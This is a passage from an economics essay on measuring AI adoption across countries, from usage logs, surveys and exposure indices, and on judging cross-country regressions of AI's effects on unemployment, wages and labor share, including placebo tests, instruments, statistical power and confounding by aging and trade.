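The total depends heavily on Claude's assumed market share. Fan and Nguyen estimate 200 million Claude conversations a week from third-party figures on monthly users, then divide by 25%, their estimate of Claude's share of professional AI use, to get 800 million for all products. With 150 million conversations and a 35% share, the total falls to $1.6 trillion. With 250 million and a 15% share, it rises to $6.1 trillion. They also report that Claude has only 3% to 4% of web traffic to AI chatbots, but reject that figure because their logs consist mainly of professional use. At 3.5%, the same formula would give about $19 trillion, almost a quarter of the combined GDP, which is hard to believe. But the claim that the logs are mainly professional also looks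 doubtful, since Anthropic classified only 46% of Claude conversations in November 2025 as work. Claude itself estimated the hours saved.

None of this affects comparisons between countries, because the market share is a single number that scales every country equally. Valuing saved hours at the wage is a bigger problem for studying wages or the labor share. Suppose two countries each have a GDP of $100,000 per worker, and AI saves each worker 50 hours out of 2,000 a year. Workers earn $60,000 in the first country and $50,000 in the second, so an hour is worth $30 in the first and $25 in the second. AI's measured value is then 1.5% of GDP in the first country and 1.25% in the second. AI use is identical, but the country with the higher labor share appears to get more from AI, and a regression would wrongly suggest that AI raises the labor share. Measuring hours saved per worker, without multiplying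 by the wage, would avoid this.

Fan and Nguyen also measure how concentrated the time savings are in well-paid occupations. A score of 0 means the savings are spread in proportion to employment, and a score near 1 means almost all of them go to the best-paid occupations. The United States scores 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98. Professional occupations employ fewer than 5% of Tanzanian workers, so even heavy AI use among them would barely change the national average wage.

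### Does income explain AI use?

Rich countries use more AI, so any comparison of wages has to separate the effect of AI from the effect of being rich. In the September 2025 data, a country with 1% higher GDP per working-age person has a Claude usage score about 0.69% higher, and income accounts for 71% of the variation in scores.

Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalyzed Anthropic's data on 114 countries and found that the slope differs widely across income groups. It is 0.76 among the poorest 38 countries, 0.44 among the middle 38, and 0.63 among the richest 38. Anthropic's confidence interval for the overall slope runs from 0.61 to 0.77. When Strauss let each group have its own slope while pulling the three toward a common average, the interval widened to between 0.33 and 0.74.

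The middle group ranges from South Africa, with a GDP of $9,273 per working-age person, to Poland, with $38,209. A slope of 0.69 predicts that Poland would use Claude about 2.7 times as much per person as South Africa, while a slope of 0.44 predicts 1.9 times as much.

The slopes alone don't establish Strauss's conclusion that middle-income countries are adopting AI beyond what their wealth predicts. A flat slope means that the richer countries in the group use AI little more than the poorer ones, but the group as a whole could still lie above or below the overall line. Each group's slope is also less certain than the overall one, because it covers a third of the countries and a narrower range of incomes. Strauss's claim that the regression cannot show whether AI will widen the gap in living standards is better supported, because the regression measures how income relates to AI use, not how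 AI use affects productivity.

In a study of wages, a single control for income may adjust AI use by the wrong amount. Suppose one middle-income country is 50% richer than another and both lie exactly on the 0.44 line. An analyst who adjusts with a slope of 0.69 will conclude that the richer country uses about 10% less AI than its income predicts. This false shortfall grows with income, so anything else that makes wages grow faster or slower in richer countries will bias the estimated effect of AI. Letting the income slope differ between groups reduces the error. If doing so changes the estimated effect of AI a great deal, much of the original estimate came from income.

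### Surveys of firms and workers

Surveys can cover every AI product at once, and the effects of AI as well as its use. Between November 2025 and January 2026, teams in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia asked nearly 6,000 senior executives the same questions. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary of the study by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 69% of firms used some form of AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States.

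More than 90% of the executives reported no change in employment from AI over the previous three years, and 89% reported no change in labor productivity. The average productivity gain was 0.29%. Over the next three years, they expected productivity to rise by 1.4% and employment to fall by 0.7%, with about two thirds of the reduction coming from less hiring. US employees expected employment at their firms to rise by 0.5%, while US executives expected it to fall by 1.2%. These expectations are useful for planning but are weak evidence about what AI does.

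A yes-or-no question about AI use also doesn't measure how much people use it. The executives themselves used AI for about 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week, so a country where 69% of firms have adopted AI may still do very little of its work with AI.

The wording of the question matters just as much. A US Census Bureau survey that Anthropic cites found that 9.7% of firms used AI in early August 2025, an eighth of the rate in the executive survey a few months later. The Census Bureau asks whether the business used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks, which excludes much casual use. Large firms are also more likely to use AI, so the mix of firms in the sample affects the result. An analyst who took the US figure from one survey and the German figure from the other would find a large gap even if firms in both countries used AI equally.

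Even careful measures can rank countries differently. Australia is last in the executive survey and the United States is first, but Australians use Claude more per person than Americans do. Both rankings could be accurate if many individuals but fewer firms use AI in Australia, or if Claude is unusually popular there. A regression on four countries could not show which explanation is right.

Worker surveys collect answers from the people who do the tasks. The survey of 35 European countries that Henseke used records both AI use and changes in tasks for each person, so an analyst can compare workers in the same occupation across countries. But the samples are small. The survey covers about 1,050 workers per country, and if 20% of them use AI, the margin of error on that share is about 2.5 percentage points. Henseke's 344 combinations of country and occupation group average at most about 106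 workers each, and a group that size has a margin of about 8 points. Random error of this size in the AI variable usually pulls an estimated slope toward zero, so a weak result might only reflect noisy measurements.

A survey's results also depend on who answers it. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users in 2026, and about 30% of them worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of US employment. Such a survey can compare heavy users with light ones, but it can't estimate a country's adoption rate because everyone in it already uses AI.

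### Patents and investment

Patents and investment describe the supply of AI. Researchers either count a country's AI patents or compare patent text with task descriptions to score each occupation's exposure to AI. These scores have the same limits as other exposure scores. Patent counts show where people invent AI, but workers elsewhere may use it more. For example, only 21.6% of the Claude conversations in Anthropic's September 2025 data came from the United States, so a measure that assigned all use of this American product to its home country would misplace nearly four fifths of it.

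Investment is the closest measure of the quantity of AI in the formulas of the earlier sections, but a data center in one country can serve firms in many others. A small country with a large data center would appear to use a lot of AI even if its own workers used little, and neighbors that relied on it would appear to use none. National accounts also tend to record AI within broader categories such as software and computer equipment. Investment data are therefore better for studying a large economy that uses most of its own computing power than for comparing many small ones.

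### A rule for choosing

A good measure of AI use should change when people use more AI, even if nothing else changes, and should stay the same when only wages, the mix of jobs or the location of data centers change. A fixed-score exposure index meets neither condition. Fan and Nguyen's dollar value meets the first but not the second, because it also changes with wages. A worker survey meets both, within its margin of error. Anthropic's usage score also meets both for comparisons between countries at one time, provided Claude is about equally popular, relative to other AI products, in each country.

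Surveys of workers' AI use are the best starting point for studying what that use has done to wages or jobs, followed by hours saved per worker from usage logs. An exposure index can help predict use, as in Henseke's study, but should not replace it. For countries with no surveys and few logs, exposure may be the only measure available, and the result should then be described as what happened to office-heavy economies after AI arrived.

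The analyst should repeat the regression with a measure of AI use built from a different source. Suppose a ten-point rise in surveyed AI use goes with 1% higher wages, but the same rise in the usage score goes with 1% lower wages in the same countries. Averaging the two estimates would suggest no effect and hide the fact that the measures differ on which countries use AI more. The analyst should resolve those differences country by country before interpreting the sign of either estimate.

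## Running a cross-country regression and testing the result

Regressions that compare AI's effects across many countries are still rare. Murugan and colleagues did not run one because they judged that current data cannot show how AI has changed national wages or employment. They tested only whether exposure predicts AI use. *Artificial Intelligence as a Labor Market Shock* (Paul, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) did estimate an effect, by comparing unemployment in 133 countries from 2010 to 2024. The paper includes a test that counts against its main result and enough numbers for readers to redo several other tests.

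### The equation

Paul and colleagues asked whether unemployment moved differently after AI arrived in countries whose jobs were more exposed to it. They scored 40 broad occupation groups with exposure scores that predate ChatGPT, then averaged the scores for each country using its 2010 employment shares as weights. Because the shares come from 2010, later changes in the mix of jobs cannot affect the index. The regression is

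U_ct = β₁(E_c × P_t) + β₂(E_c × L_t) + γX_ct + μ_c + λ_t + ε_ct

U is the unemployment rate of country c in year t, from an International Labour Organization series that is partly modeled. E is the country's exposure index. P equals 1 from 2018 on, when early language models such as BERT and GPT-1 appeared, and 0 before. L equals 1 from 2022 on. X is the set of controls, which include GDP per person, population, economic growth and inflation. μ and λ are the country and year fixed effects, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

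Each country's exposure is constant in this study, so the regression multiplies it by the dates to compare how unemployment changed in more and less exposed countries. Suppose unemployment falls from 8% to 6% after 2018 in one country, and from 8% to 7.5% in another whose exposure is one unit lower. The first country's fall is 1.5 percentage points larger, so β₁ is −1.5. One unit is a very large difference, since the standard deviation of exposure across countries is 0.305 and the most and least exposed countries are 1.66 units apart.

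Controlling for GDP may remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure. If AI makes a country richer and the extra demand lowers unemployment, holding GDP fixed hides that benefit.

The post-2022 term also has an instrument, the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights. A first regression predicts E × L from the readiness score multiplied by L, and the main regression uses that prediction in place of E × L.

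### What the coefficients measure

The results below are in percentage points of unemployment per unit of exposure, with standard errors in brackets. The last column is the sum of the two coefficients.

| Sample | β₁, change from 2018 | β₂, further change from 2022 | Sum, 2022–2024 against 2010–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years | −1.82 (0.59) | +0.87 (0.90) | −0.95 |
| Without 2020 and 2021 | −2.57 (0.77) | +1.74 (1.36) | −0.82 |

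The first coefficient implies that a country one standard deviation more exposed than another has unemployment about 0.6 points lower. Paul and colleagues interpret this as evidence that early AI made workers more productive instead of replacing them. The second coefficient is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and they call it "indicative rather than conclusive" because language models had been in use for only about three years. They also conclude that there is little support for policies that prepare for job displacement in advance.

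Both P and L equal 1 from 2022, so β₂ measures a change from the 2018–2021 level, not from the level before 2018. The positive estimate means that exposed countries lost about half of their advantage, but their unemployment relative to other countries was still lower than before 2018.

Comparing the two rows gives a rough timeline. Relative to 2010–2017, unemployment per unit of exposure was about 2.6 points lower in 2018–2019, 1.1 points lower in 2020–2021, and 0.8 to 1.0 points lower in 2022–2024. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and jobs* (2023) reports that only 3.2% of US firms used AI between 2016 and 2018. If AI caused the lower unemployment, its effect was largest when few firms used it and shrank as use spread.

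### Were exposed countries already on a different path?

A placebo test checks for the effect in a period before the cause could have acted. Paul and colleagues took the change in each country's average unemployment between 2014–2016 and 2017–2019 and regressed it on exposure. The coefficient was −2.17, with a standard error of 0.39 and a p-value below 0.001. They accept that exposed countries were already on a different path and that β₁ partly reflects this, but they give two reasons to think AI also had some effect.

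The estimate without the pandemic years, a fall of about 2.6 points over six years, is smaller than the earlier trend would predict, not larger. The earlier trend was a fall of 2.17 points over three years, or 0.72 a year, which would give a fall of 4.3 points over six.

The second reason is that a continuing trend would have made β₂ at least as negative as β₁, whereas β₂ is positive. A steady trend of 0.72 points a year would make both coefficients negative, at about −4.3 and −2.5. But a trend that ended would fit the results. If exposed countries recovered faster from a recession and the others caught up later, β₁ would be negative and β₂ positive even if AI had no effect.

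The placebo test is also flawed because its later window includes 2018 and 2019, when P already equals 1. If the whole 2.57-point drop in those two years were an effect of AI, it would account for 1.71 of the 2.17 points, since two of the window's three years would contain it. The remaining 0.46 is little more than one standard error from zero, so the test can't establish whether the fall began before 2018. A clean version would stop in 2017, for instance by comparing 2011–2013 with 2015–2017.

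The timing of the fall in unemployment doesn't support the claim that AI caused it. If the fall began before 2018, AI did not cause it. If it began in 2018, AI would have had to lower unemployment across whole economies within months of the first modern language models, when almost no firms used them.

An event study would separate these possibilities better than a single placebo. It replaces P and L with a variable for each year, so each year has its own coefficient on exposure. If the comparison is sound, the coefficients stay near zero until the start date and move afterwards. Flat coefficients before that date are reassuring only if the test could have detected a trend. With a standard error of 0.39, a placebo would reliably detect only a prior change of about 1.1 points or more.

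Exposed groups can also be on a worse trend to begin with. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) compares unemployment risk in more and less exposed US occupations quarter by quarter, and finds that the exposed ones were already doing worse before ChatGPT's release. An analyst who began that comparison in late 2022 would attribute to language models a decline that was already under way. The same problem appears in European data. In *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026) ran four comparisons around the release of ChatGPT, and three failed the test for earlier trends. The fourth, which used employment growth as its outcome, passed and showed no change after the release.

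### What the instrument can fix

Paul and colleagues use an instrument because firms that choose to adopt AI may differ from the rest. But instead of a measure of adoption, their regression uses an index, the 2010 mix of jobs multiplied by fixed occupation scores, which no firm could have chosen in response to ChatGPT. The instrument replaces this index with the part of it that government readiness predicts, and that part is probably closer to a measure of national income. It would be more natural to do as Henseke did and make measured AI use the explanatory variable and exposure part of the instrument.

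The instrument also applies only to the post-2022 term. The significant coefficient, β₁, comes from an ordinary comparison of countries with different job mixes, so its stability when the instrument changes is little evidence that it measures AI.

For the post-2022 term, the instrument is valid only if readiness affects unemployment through AI exposure alone, given the controls. The placebo results count against this, because readiness also predicts the fall in unemployment between 2014–2016 and 2017–2019 (coefficient −3.41, standard error 0.82). The overlap with 2018 and 2019 doesn't matter here, because the instrument is supposed to isolate the effect of language models after 2022.

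The index's components suggest why. *Data Critique*, a review of the Oxford data, lists sources such as the Worldwide Governance Indicators, the World Economic Forum's survey of executives, and measures of telecommunications and human capital. Oxford Insights usually fills in a country's missing figures with the average for countries in the same region and income group. A country that scores well is likely to be rich and well governed, which can affect unemployment in many ways. The index also dates from 2024, the last year of the data, so a government whose economy did well after 2018 may have had more money to improve its readiness.

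Paul and colleagues' main defense is that a second instrument, the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, gives similar results. That index is also built from general indicators, including wireless broadband subscriptions, the cost of internet access and the number of secure servers. Two instruments that both reflect general development will give similar results even if both are invalid. The F-statistic of 110.7 does not establish validity either, because a strong instrument can still be invalid.

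An earlier version of the study makes the assumption harder to accept. *Artificial Intelligence as a Labor Market Shock* (Paul, Goenka and colleagues, 2026), released in April, a month before the 133-country paper, set out a design for 75 countries in which the effect of exposure on unemployment depended on the IMF's preparedness index. Under that design, two countries with equal exposure but different preparedness can have different unemployment after 2018. The May design rules this out for the years after 2022. The two assumptions can't both hold, and the choice between them should not depend on which one gives the preferred result.

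### When can an exposure index show cause and effect?

Economists call an index like this a shift-share variable, because it combines shares that differ between countries (the mix of jobs) with shifts common to all countries (the AI scores). Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, explain that a comparison using such a variable can be valid for either of two reasons.

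The regression can show the effect of AI if there are many shifts, here the occupations' AI scores, and they are as good as random. If a lottery assigned the scores, countries with high scores would be typical in every other way. Real scores are high in office work and low in farm work, and office work has also been affected by remote working, cloud software and other changes.

The other is that the shares meet a parallel-trends condition, meaning that without AI, unemployment would have followed similar trends in countries with many professionals and countries with few. The study's placebo test casts doubt on this condition. Borusyak and colleagues add that the condition is more believable when the shares measure exposure only to the shock of interest. A country's mix of jobs measures exposure to almost any shock that affects professionals and farm workers differently, including shocks from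 aging and trade.

*Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026) recommends finding the shares that most influence the estimate and testing those separately. In this study the share of professionals is an obvious candidate, and the analyst could run the placebo test on it alone.

### Two indices that are nearly the same

Paul and colleagues report six versions of their regression, formed from two exposure indices, two instruments and two samples of countries. β₁ is negative and significant in all six, and β₂ is positive and insignificant in all six. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the second exposure index, which uses scores designed for language models, has a correlation of 0.985 with the first across countries. The two indices also give nearly the same estimates, −0.55 and −0.60 points of unemployment per standard deviation.

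The authors conclude that their findings do not depend on which exposure scores they use. That is true, but it weakens the case that AI explains the findings. If scores made for different generations of AI rank countries almost identically, a score for exposure to spreadsheets would probably give the same result.

A robustness check is useful only if it could have produced a different answer. Using the Atlas scores from Garg and colleagues, which let the same task's exposure vary by country, would have been a harder test. So would replacing exposure with income per person and keeping everything else the same. If the coefficient on income is also about −0.6 per standard deviation, the original result reflects a difference between rich and poor countries.

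### How large an effect could the study have found?

An insignificant result can mean that there is no effect or that the data are too noisy to show one. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists, and by convention it should be at least 80% at the 5% significance level. The smallest effect that meets this standard is about 2.8 standard errors, because an estimate must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the true effect must be another 0.84 above that threshold for the estimate to exceed it 80% of the time.

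For the post-2022 coefficient:

- Per unit of exposure, the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.895, or 2.5 percentage points of unemployment.
- Per standard deviation of exposure, it is 2.5 × 0.305, or 0.76 points. Average unemployment in the data is 7.4%.

Paul and colleagues argue that the null result is informative because at least one of their six versions would have detected a negative effect half the size of the post-2018 one. But their regressions had little chance of detecting an effect that small. The post-2018 coefficient has a magnitude of 1.82, and half of that is 0.91, or 1.02 standard errors. To be significant, the estimate would have to be another 0.94 standard errors further from zero by chance, which has a probability of about 17%. Even in the most precise version, the probability is only 19%. Running six versions doesn't create six independent chances, because they use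 mostly the same countries, the same outcome and nearly the same index. An effect as large as the full post-2018 coefficient would be detected only about half the time.

The test has even less power because the variable L equals 1 for all of 2022, but OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 of that year. If unemployment responded only in 2023 and 2024, the coefficient would average two affected years with one unaffected year and capture two thirds of the effect. The chance of detecting an effect of 0.91 would then fall to about 10%.

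The 95% confidence interval, −0.90 to 2.64 points per unit, leads to the same conclusion. The data are consistent with language models having lowered unemployment in the most exposed country, relative to the least exposed, by 1.5 points or raised it by 4.4.

Bertamini and colleagues point out that an insignificant estimate is always smaller than the smallest effect its own standard error could reliably detect, so comparing the two adds no information. The benchmark has to come from outside the estimate. Paul and colleagues' half-sized effect is one such benchmark. Another is the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which AI raises unemployment by 0.1 points by 2030. To detect 0.1 points per standard deviation of exposure, the standard error would have to fall from 0.895 to about 0.12, which would take roughly 58 times as much independent data, far more than a few additional years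 would provide.

### Why the standard errors may be too small

The calculation above takes the published standard errors as correct. Paul and colleagues cluster them by country, which allows for similarities in a country's unemployment from one year to the next, but not for similarities between countries. The Netherlands and Switzerland both have many professionals, so a shock to professional work raises or lowers unemployment in both, and the two countries are not independent pieces of evidence.

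Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018), in *Shift-Share Designs*, measured how much this can matter. They generated random industry shocks, used them to build an exposure variable for US local labor markets, and tested whether it affected real employment outcomes. The variable could not have had any effect, so a correct test at the 5% level would find an effect about 5% of the time. The usual tests found one in up to 55% of the samples. *On the Use of Design-Based Simulations* (2026) makes the same point about clustering by region, which misses the link between distant regions with similar exposure.

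An analyst can apply this test to countries by assigning random AI scores to the 40 occupation groups, rebuilding every country's index, rerunning the regression, and repeating the process a thousand times. If random scores often give a coefficient at least as many standard errors from zero as the real scores do, the published p-value of 0.002 is too low.

A few unusual countries can also dominate a regression that covers many. Bertamini and colleagues compared employment growth in 24 European countries with an index of AI hiring from the OECD's AI observatory. A one-standard-deviation higher index was associated with employment growth that was 0.47 points lower (standard error 0.24). But much of the information came from small or volatile countries. The estimate shrank to −0.35 without Türkiye and grew to −0.73 without Estonia.

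They express this as an effective number of clusters, meaning the number of equally influential countries that would carry the same information. Their estimates range from 2.3 to 5.5, depending on the method. With so few clusters, the smallest detectable effect rises from 2.8 standard errors to about 3.6 with 5.5 effective clusters and 8.9 with 2.3, which is between 1.8 and 4.5 times the estimate. Paul and colleagues' 133 countries are probably less concentrated, but the analyst should check by dropping one country at a time.

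A single year can affect the result as much as a single country. In a second sample that runs to 2025, Bertamini and colleagues again found a negative association, but it disappeared when they excluded 2021, the year European statisticians redesigned the Labour Force Survey.

Their sharpest criticism concerns the hiring index, which compares growth in the hiring of people with AI skills to growth in all hiring. Suppose a country's firms hire 100 AI specialists in each of two years, while total hiring falls from 10,000 to 9,000. The index rises by about 11% although firms hired no more specialists than before, and employment growth slows because they hired fewer people overall. The regression would then link AI hiring to slower employment growth, even if AI had no effect on anyone's job. Country and year effects don't remove this problem, because the OECD observatory publishes the ratio without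 the two counts behind it.

### Comparing occupations within countries

An older study avoids some of these problems by comparing occupations. Georgieff and Hyee (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, studied 36 occupations in 23 OECD countries between 2012 and 2019. They estimated

Y_ij = α_j + βA_ij + γX_ij + u_ij

where Y is the percentage change in the number of workers in occupation i of country j, and A is that occupation's AI exposure in that country. The country effect α removes everything that changed employment equally across a country's occupations, such as a general recovery from a recession. The main threat now comes from whatever else affected exposed occupations, so the controls in X include exposure to software, robots, offshoring and trade.

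Across all occupations, employment grew faster where exposure was higher, but the link was no longer statistically significant once Georgieff and Hyee added almost any of the controls. They then split the sample into three groups by how many workers use a computer. The positive link held only in the group with the highest computer use, where one standard deviation more exposure was associated with 5.7 percentage points more employment growth over the seven years, compared with average growth of 10.8% in the whole sample. Where computer use was low, weekly hours fell by about 13 minutes more per standard deviation of exposure, though this result disappeared when they compared only occupations within the same broad occupational group.

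They suggest that workers with digital skills can use AI to do more valuable work, while others cannot. This is plausible, but they do not claim to have shown cause and effect. With an alternative measure of exposure, the link was positive but statistically insignificant, even in the group with high computer use. The study also ends three years before ChatGPT, so it covers the effects of image recognition and prediction software at a time when few firms used either.

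The design tests a narrower question than Paul and colleagues asked. Because α removes national changes, β measures whether exposed occupations grew faster than others in the same country, not whether AI raised total employment. If AI raised employment by 3% in every occupation, β would be zero.

The direction of the relationship remains unclear in more recent occupation data. Bertamini and colleagues tested whether European employment grew more slowly in exposed occupations when their country's AI hiring index was high. The link was negative for all five measures of exposure, but the p-value rose to 0.16 after they allowed for the small effective number of countries. Overall, employment still grew faster in the more exposed occupations, both before and after generative AI arrived.

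### A checklist for judging a regression

1. **Fix the design first.** Write down the outcome, the start date and the sign expected under each hypothesis before running anything. If an earlier version exists, find out what changed and why.
2. **Convert the coefficient.** Express it per standard deviation of AI and as the gap between the most and least exposed countries. Then ask whether the amount of AI in use at the time could have caused it.
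3. **Check what each coefficient is relative to.** When date variables overlap, add the coefficients before describing the later period.
4. **Plot the effect year by year.** It should be near zero before the start date, and any placebo window should end before that date.
5. **Run the placebo on the instrument too.** An instrument that predicts the outcome before the cause existed is probably measuring something else.
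6. **Replace AI with something that isn't AI.** Try income per person or the share of office workers. If the result stays the same, it is not specific to AI.
7. **Discount similar checks.** Two measures with a correlation above about 0.95 count as one.
8. **Drop countries and years one at a time.** Begin with the smallest countries, the pandemic years and any year in which a survey changed.
9. **Test the standard errors.** Random occupation scores should produce a significant result about 5% of the time.
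10. **Multiply the standard error by 2.8.** Compare the answer with an effect size from outside the regression. If the plausible effect is smaller, an insignificant result says almost nothing about whether AI has had that effect.

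## Separating AI from aging, trade and the business cycle

Even a well-designed regression can produce an estimate of AI's effect that includes the effects of other changes. While AI was spreading, populations aged, trade patterns shifted and economies recovered from the pandemic, and each of these changed jobs and wages by different amounts in different countries. With rough numbers for how strongly a confounder is associated with AI adoption and how much it affects jobs or wages, an analyst can calculate how far it distorts the estimate, and in which direction.

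### The omitted-variable formula

If a regression leaves out a confounder, it estimates

estimated slope = β + γ × δ

Here β is the true effect of AI on the outcome, and γ is the effect of the confounder on the outcome, holding AI adoption fixed. δ is the slope of the confounder on AI adoption, or how much more of the confounder a country has, on average, for each extra point of adoption. The bias is γ × δ, so a confounder causes no bias if either number is zero.

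In an invented example, each percentage point of AI adoption truly raises unemployment by 0.05 points. Aging lowers unemployment by 0.3 points per unit, where a unit is one more older person for every 100 middle-aged ones. Countries have aged by 0.4 units more for each extra point of adoption. A regression that omits aging gives

0.05 + (−0.3 × 0.4) = −0.07

If AI adoption differs by 10 points between two countries, AI adds 0.5 points to unemployment in the country with more of it, but aging subtracts 1.2, so unemployment there is 0.7 points lower. AI therefore appears to protect jobs even though it is destroying them. With these values of β and γ, the correlation has the wrong sign whenever δ is above 0.17. Adding more countries would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

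With several confounders, the biases add up and can cancel. Suppose import competition raises unemployment by 0.2 points per unit and is 0.6 units higher for each additional point of AI adoption. Its bias is 0.2 × 0.6 = +0.12, which exactly offsets the bias from aging, so the regression happens to give the true effect of 0.05. An analyst who controls for aging alone gets 0.17, more than three times the true effect (assuming that trade and aging are related only through their links with AI). A change in the estimate after adding a control therefore doesn't show that the new estimate is better.

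A poor measure of the confounder leaves some of the bias. If a crude measure of aging removes half of the bias, the estimate is −0.01, which still has the wrong sign.

### Aging

Aging is a confounder because it affects both the number of workers and the incentive to replace them. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, studied 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They argue that middle-aged and younger workers do most of the manual work in factories, so a country short of them has more reason to buy robots. They measured aging as the expected change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people over 56 to people aged 21 to 55, and compared it with the yearly increase in robots per thousand industrial workers.

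A 20-point larger rise in the ratio, roughly the difference between Germany and the United States, was associated with 0.15 more robots per thousand workers each year. Over the whole period, that adds up to about three robots per thousand workers, or half the gap between the two countries. Aging alone explains about 35% of the differences in robot adoption between countries. The paper's introduction also gives a figure close to half, which seems to come from a regression that includes regional indicators.

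Workers move to countries where jobs are plentiful, so automation could affect aging instead of the reverse. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used birth rates from 1950 to 1984 as an instrument for aging, since parents were not responding to robots that firms would buy decades later. The slope rose only from 0.73 to 0.78. In a placebo test, aging between 1950 and 1990 did not predict robot adoption after 1993.

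It is unclear whether aging is correlated with AI adoption as it is with robot adoption. The study found no link between aging and either computer imports or computer patents. Older workers are also more likely than middle-aged ones to do office and service work, which is the work most exposed to AI, so the shortage of factory workers that comes with aging gives firms no special reason to buy chatbots. But rich countries tend to have older populations and use more AI, so the two may still be correlated. An analyst should estimate δ from data on AI adoption rather than use the estimate for robots.

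The same confounder can push different outcomes in opposite directions. Suppose two countries each have a labor force of 1,000, of whom 950 have jobs, and automation has no effect on anyone. In the aging country, 100 people retire and no young people replace them. Employers fill some of the empty positions from among the unemployed, so unemployment falls from 5% to 4%, and 864 of the remaining 900 people have jobs. If the aging country also automated 20 points more of its work, the comparison gives:

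- **Total employment:** 9.1% lower in the aging country, or 0.45% lower per point of automation. Automation looks like a substitute for labor.
- **Unemployment:** 1 point lower, or 0.05 points lower per point of automation. Automation looks like a complement.

Other outcomes have the same problem. Scarce labor tends to raise wages, which makes automation look like a complement. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that aging raised the relative wages of manufacturing workers. Aging also seems to lower the labor share, which makes automation look like a substitute. Across industries in 24 countries from 1995 to 2007, a 10-point larger rise in the aging ratio was associated with a labor share 3.3 points lower (standard error 1.2), and the fall was generally larger in industries with more scope for automation. If the same relationship held today, the labor shares of two countries 20 points apart in aging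 would diverge by about half a point a year even without AI.

Robots probably caused part of that decline. Glover and Short (2020), in *Demographic Origins of the Decline in Labor's Share*, offer another explanation based on aging. Older workers change jobs less often, so their employers face less competition for them and can pay them less relative to what they produce. An older workforce then has a lower labor share even if technology doesn't change.

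The simplest way to separate AI from aging is to use an outcome that retirement barely affects, such as the employment rate of people aged 25 to 54. Comparing workers of the same age also helps. In US local labor markets, robots reduced employment and wages mainly among people aged 35 to 54 and had no effect on those over 65. Aging alone would not produce such losses within an age group.

The analyst should also control for aging, preferably as predicted from past birth rates. Birth rates from decades ago cannot respond to AI, so this control removes none of AI's effect. Controlling for the share of older people in the workforce is riskier. If AI takes over bookkeeping and older bookkeepers retire early, that share falls because of AI, and holding it constant hides some of the lost jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo similarly call changes in schooling and in women's employment possible "bad controls"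 because aging affects them.

Even a safe control can make an estimate less precise and amplify the bias from other confounders. If aging explained 35% of the differences in AI adoption, controlling for it would leave only 65% of that variation for estimating AI's effect. The standard error would grow by about a quarter, other things equal, and the bias from any remaining confounder unrelated to aging would grow by about half.

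Aging predicts robot adoption well, but it also changes employment, wages and the labor share directly, so it is not a valid instrument for automation.

### Trade

Trade can lower the labor share without any change in technology. Suppose a company has $100 million left after paying its suppliers. Assembly accounts for $40 million, of which workers receive 80%, and machining for $60 million, of which workers receive 50%. The labor share is 62%. If the company switches to cheaper foreign assembly and keeps only the machining, its labor share falls to 50%. If many companies in a country did this while adopting AI, AI would seem to be displacing workers there.

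Reshef and Santoni (2019), in *Are Your Labor Shares Set in Beijing?*, tested how far trade explains the fall in labor shares in about 40 countries between 1995 and 2014. They focused on global value chains, in which companies in several countries each add part of a product's value. Labor shares fell faster between 2001, when China joined the World Trade Organization, and 2007, then partly recovered. Over the same years, countries sold more inputs to producers abroad, which economists call forward participation. Making those inputs takes relatively more capital, and less marketing and management, than producing for households. China accounted for 30% of the growth in forward participation between 1995 and 2007.

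In the journal version of the paper, Reshef and Santoni (2023) tested whether this association was causal. They built an instrument from a gravity model, which predicts trade from features such as the distance between countries, and concluded that forward participation caused the faster fall in labor shares.

Other studies disagree about whether trade raises or lowers labor shares. Dreger, Fourne and Holtemoeller (2022) found that trade in value added, which counts only what each country contributes to a product, lowered labor shares in emerging markets but raised them in advanced countries. *Does Global Value Chain Participation Depress Labor Shares in Manufacturing?* (2026) covers 44 countries from 1995 to 2022 and reports that forward participation raised labor shares in developing countries. Backward participation, meaning the use of imported inputs, lowered the shares of low- and medium-skilled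 workers in both rich and poor countries. A single control for trade openness would average these effects and could leave bias in either direction. A safer regression would include forward and backward participation separately and let their effects differ between rich and poor countries.

Timing and workers' skill levels also help separate AI from trade. The share of manufacturing value added that foreign producers paid for rose from 18.9% to 26% between 1995 and 2007, but by only 1.6 points in the next seven years. The trade shock that Reshef and Santoni measured is therefore more likely to be mistaken for an effect of robots and software than for one of generative AI, although recent tariff changes could be a new trade shock. In their data, skilled workers' share of income rose throughout the period, so less skilled workers' share fell by more than the total labor share. If the labor share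 of clerks and professionals falls while that of factory workers holds steady, AI is a more likely cause than this kind of trade.

Comparing only work that faces little import competition, such as hospital administration or local government, also helps. But AI can itself change trade. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI may lower language barriers or lead multinational companies to bring customer service back home. If automatic translation lets a company move its call center abroad, controlling for current imports removes the resulting job losses from the estimated effect of AI. Controlling for trade patterns from before 2022 instead avoids this problem.

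### Countries that gain or lose from their neighbors' AI

Trade also undermines the comparison itself, because a country that uses no AI still buys from and competes with countries that do. Filippucci and colleagues, economists at the OECD and Harvard's Growth Lab, estimated the size of these links over the next decade. They calculated each industry's productivity gain in each country as

gain = 30% × share of tasks exposed to AI × increase in the share of firms using AI

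The 30% is an average from experiments on individual tasks. If half of an industry's tasks are exposed and adoption rises by 40 percentage points, productivity rises by 6%. These gains were then entered into a model of trade between 76 countries and the rest of the world, in which higher productivity lowers prices and buyers switch suppliers.

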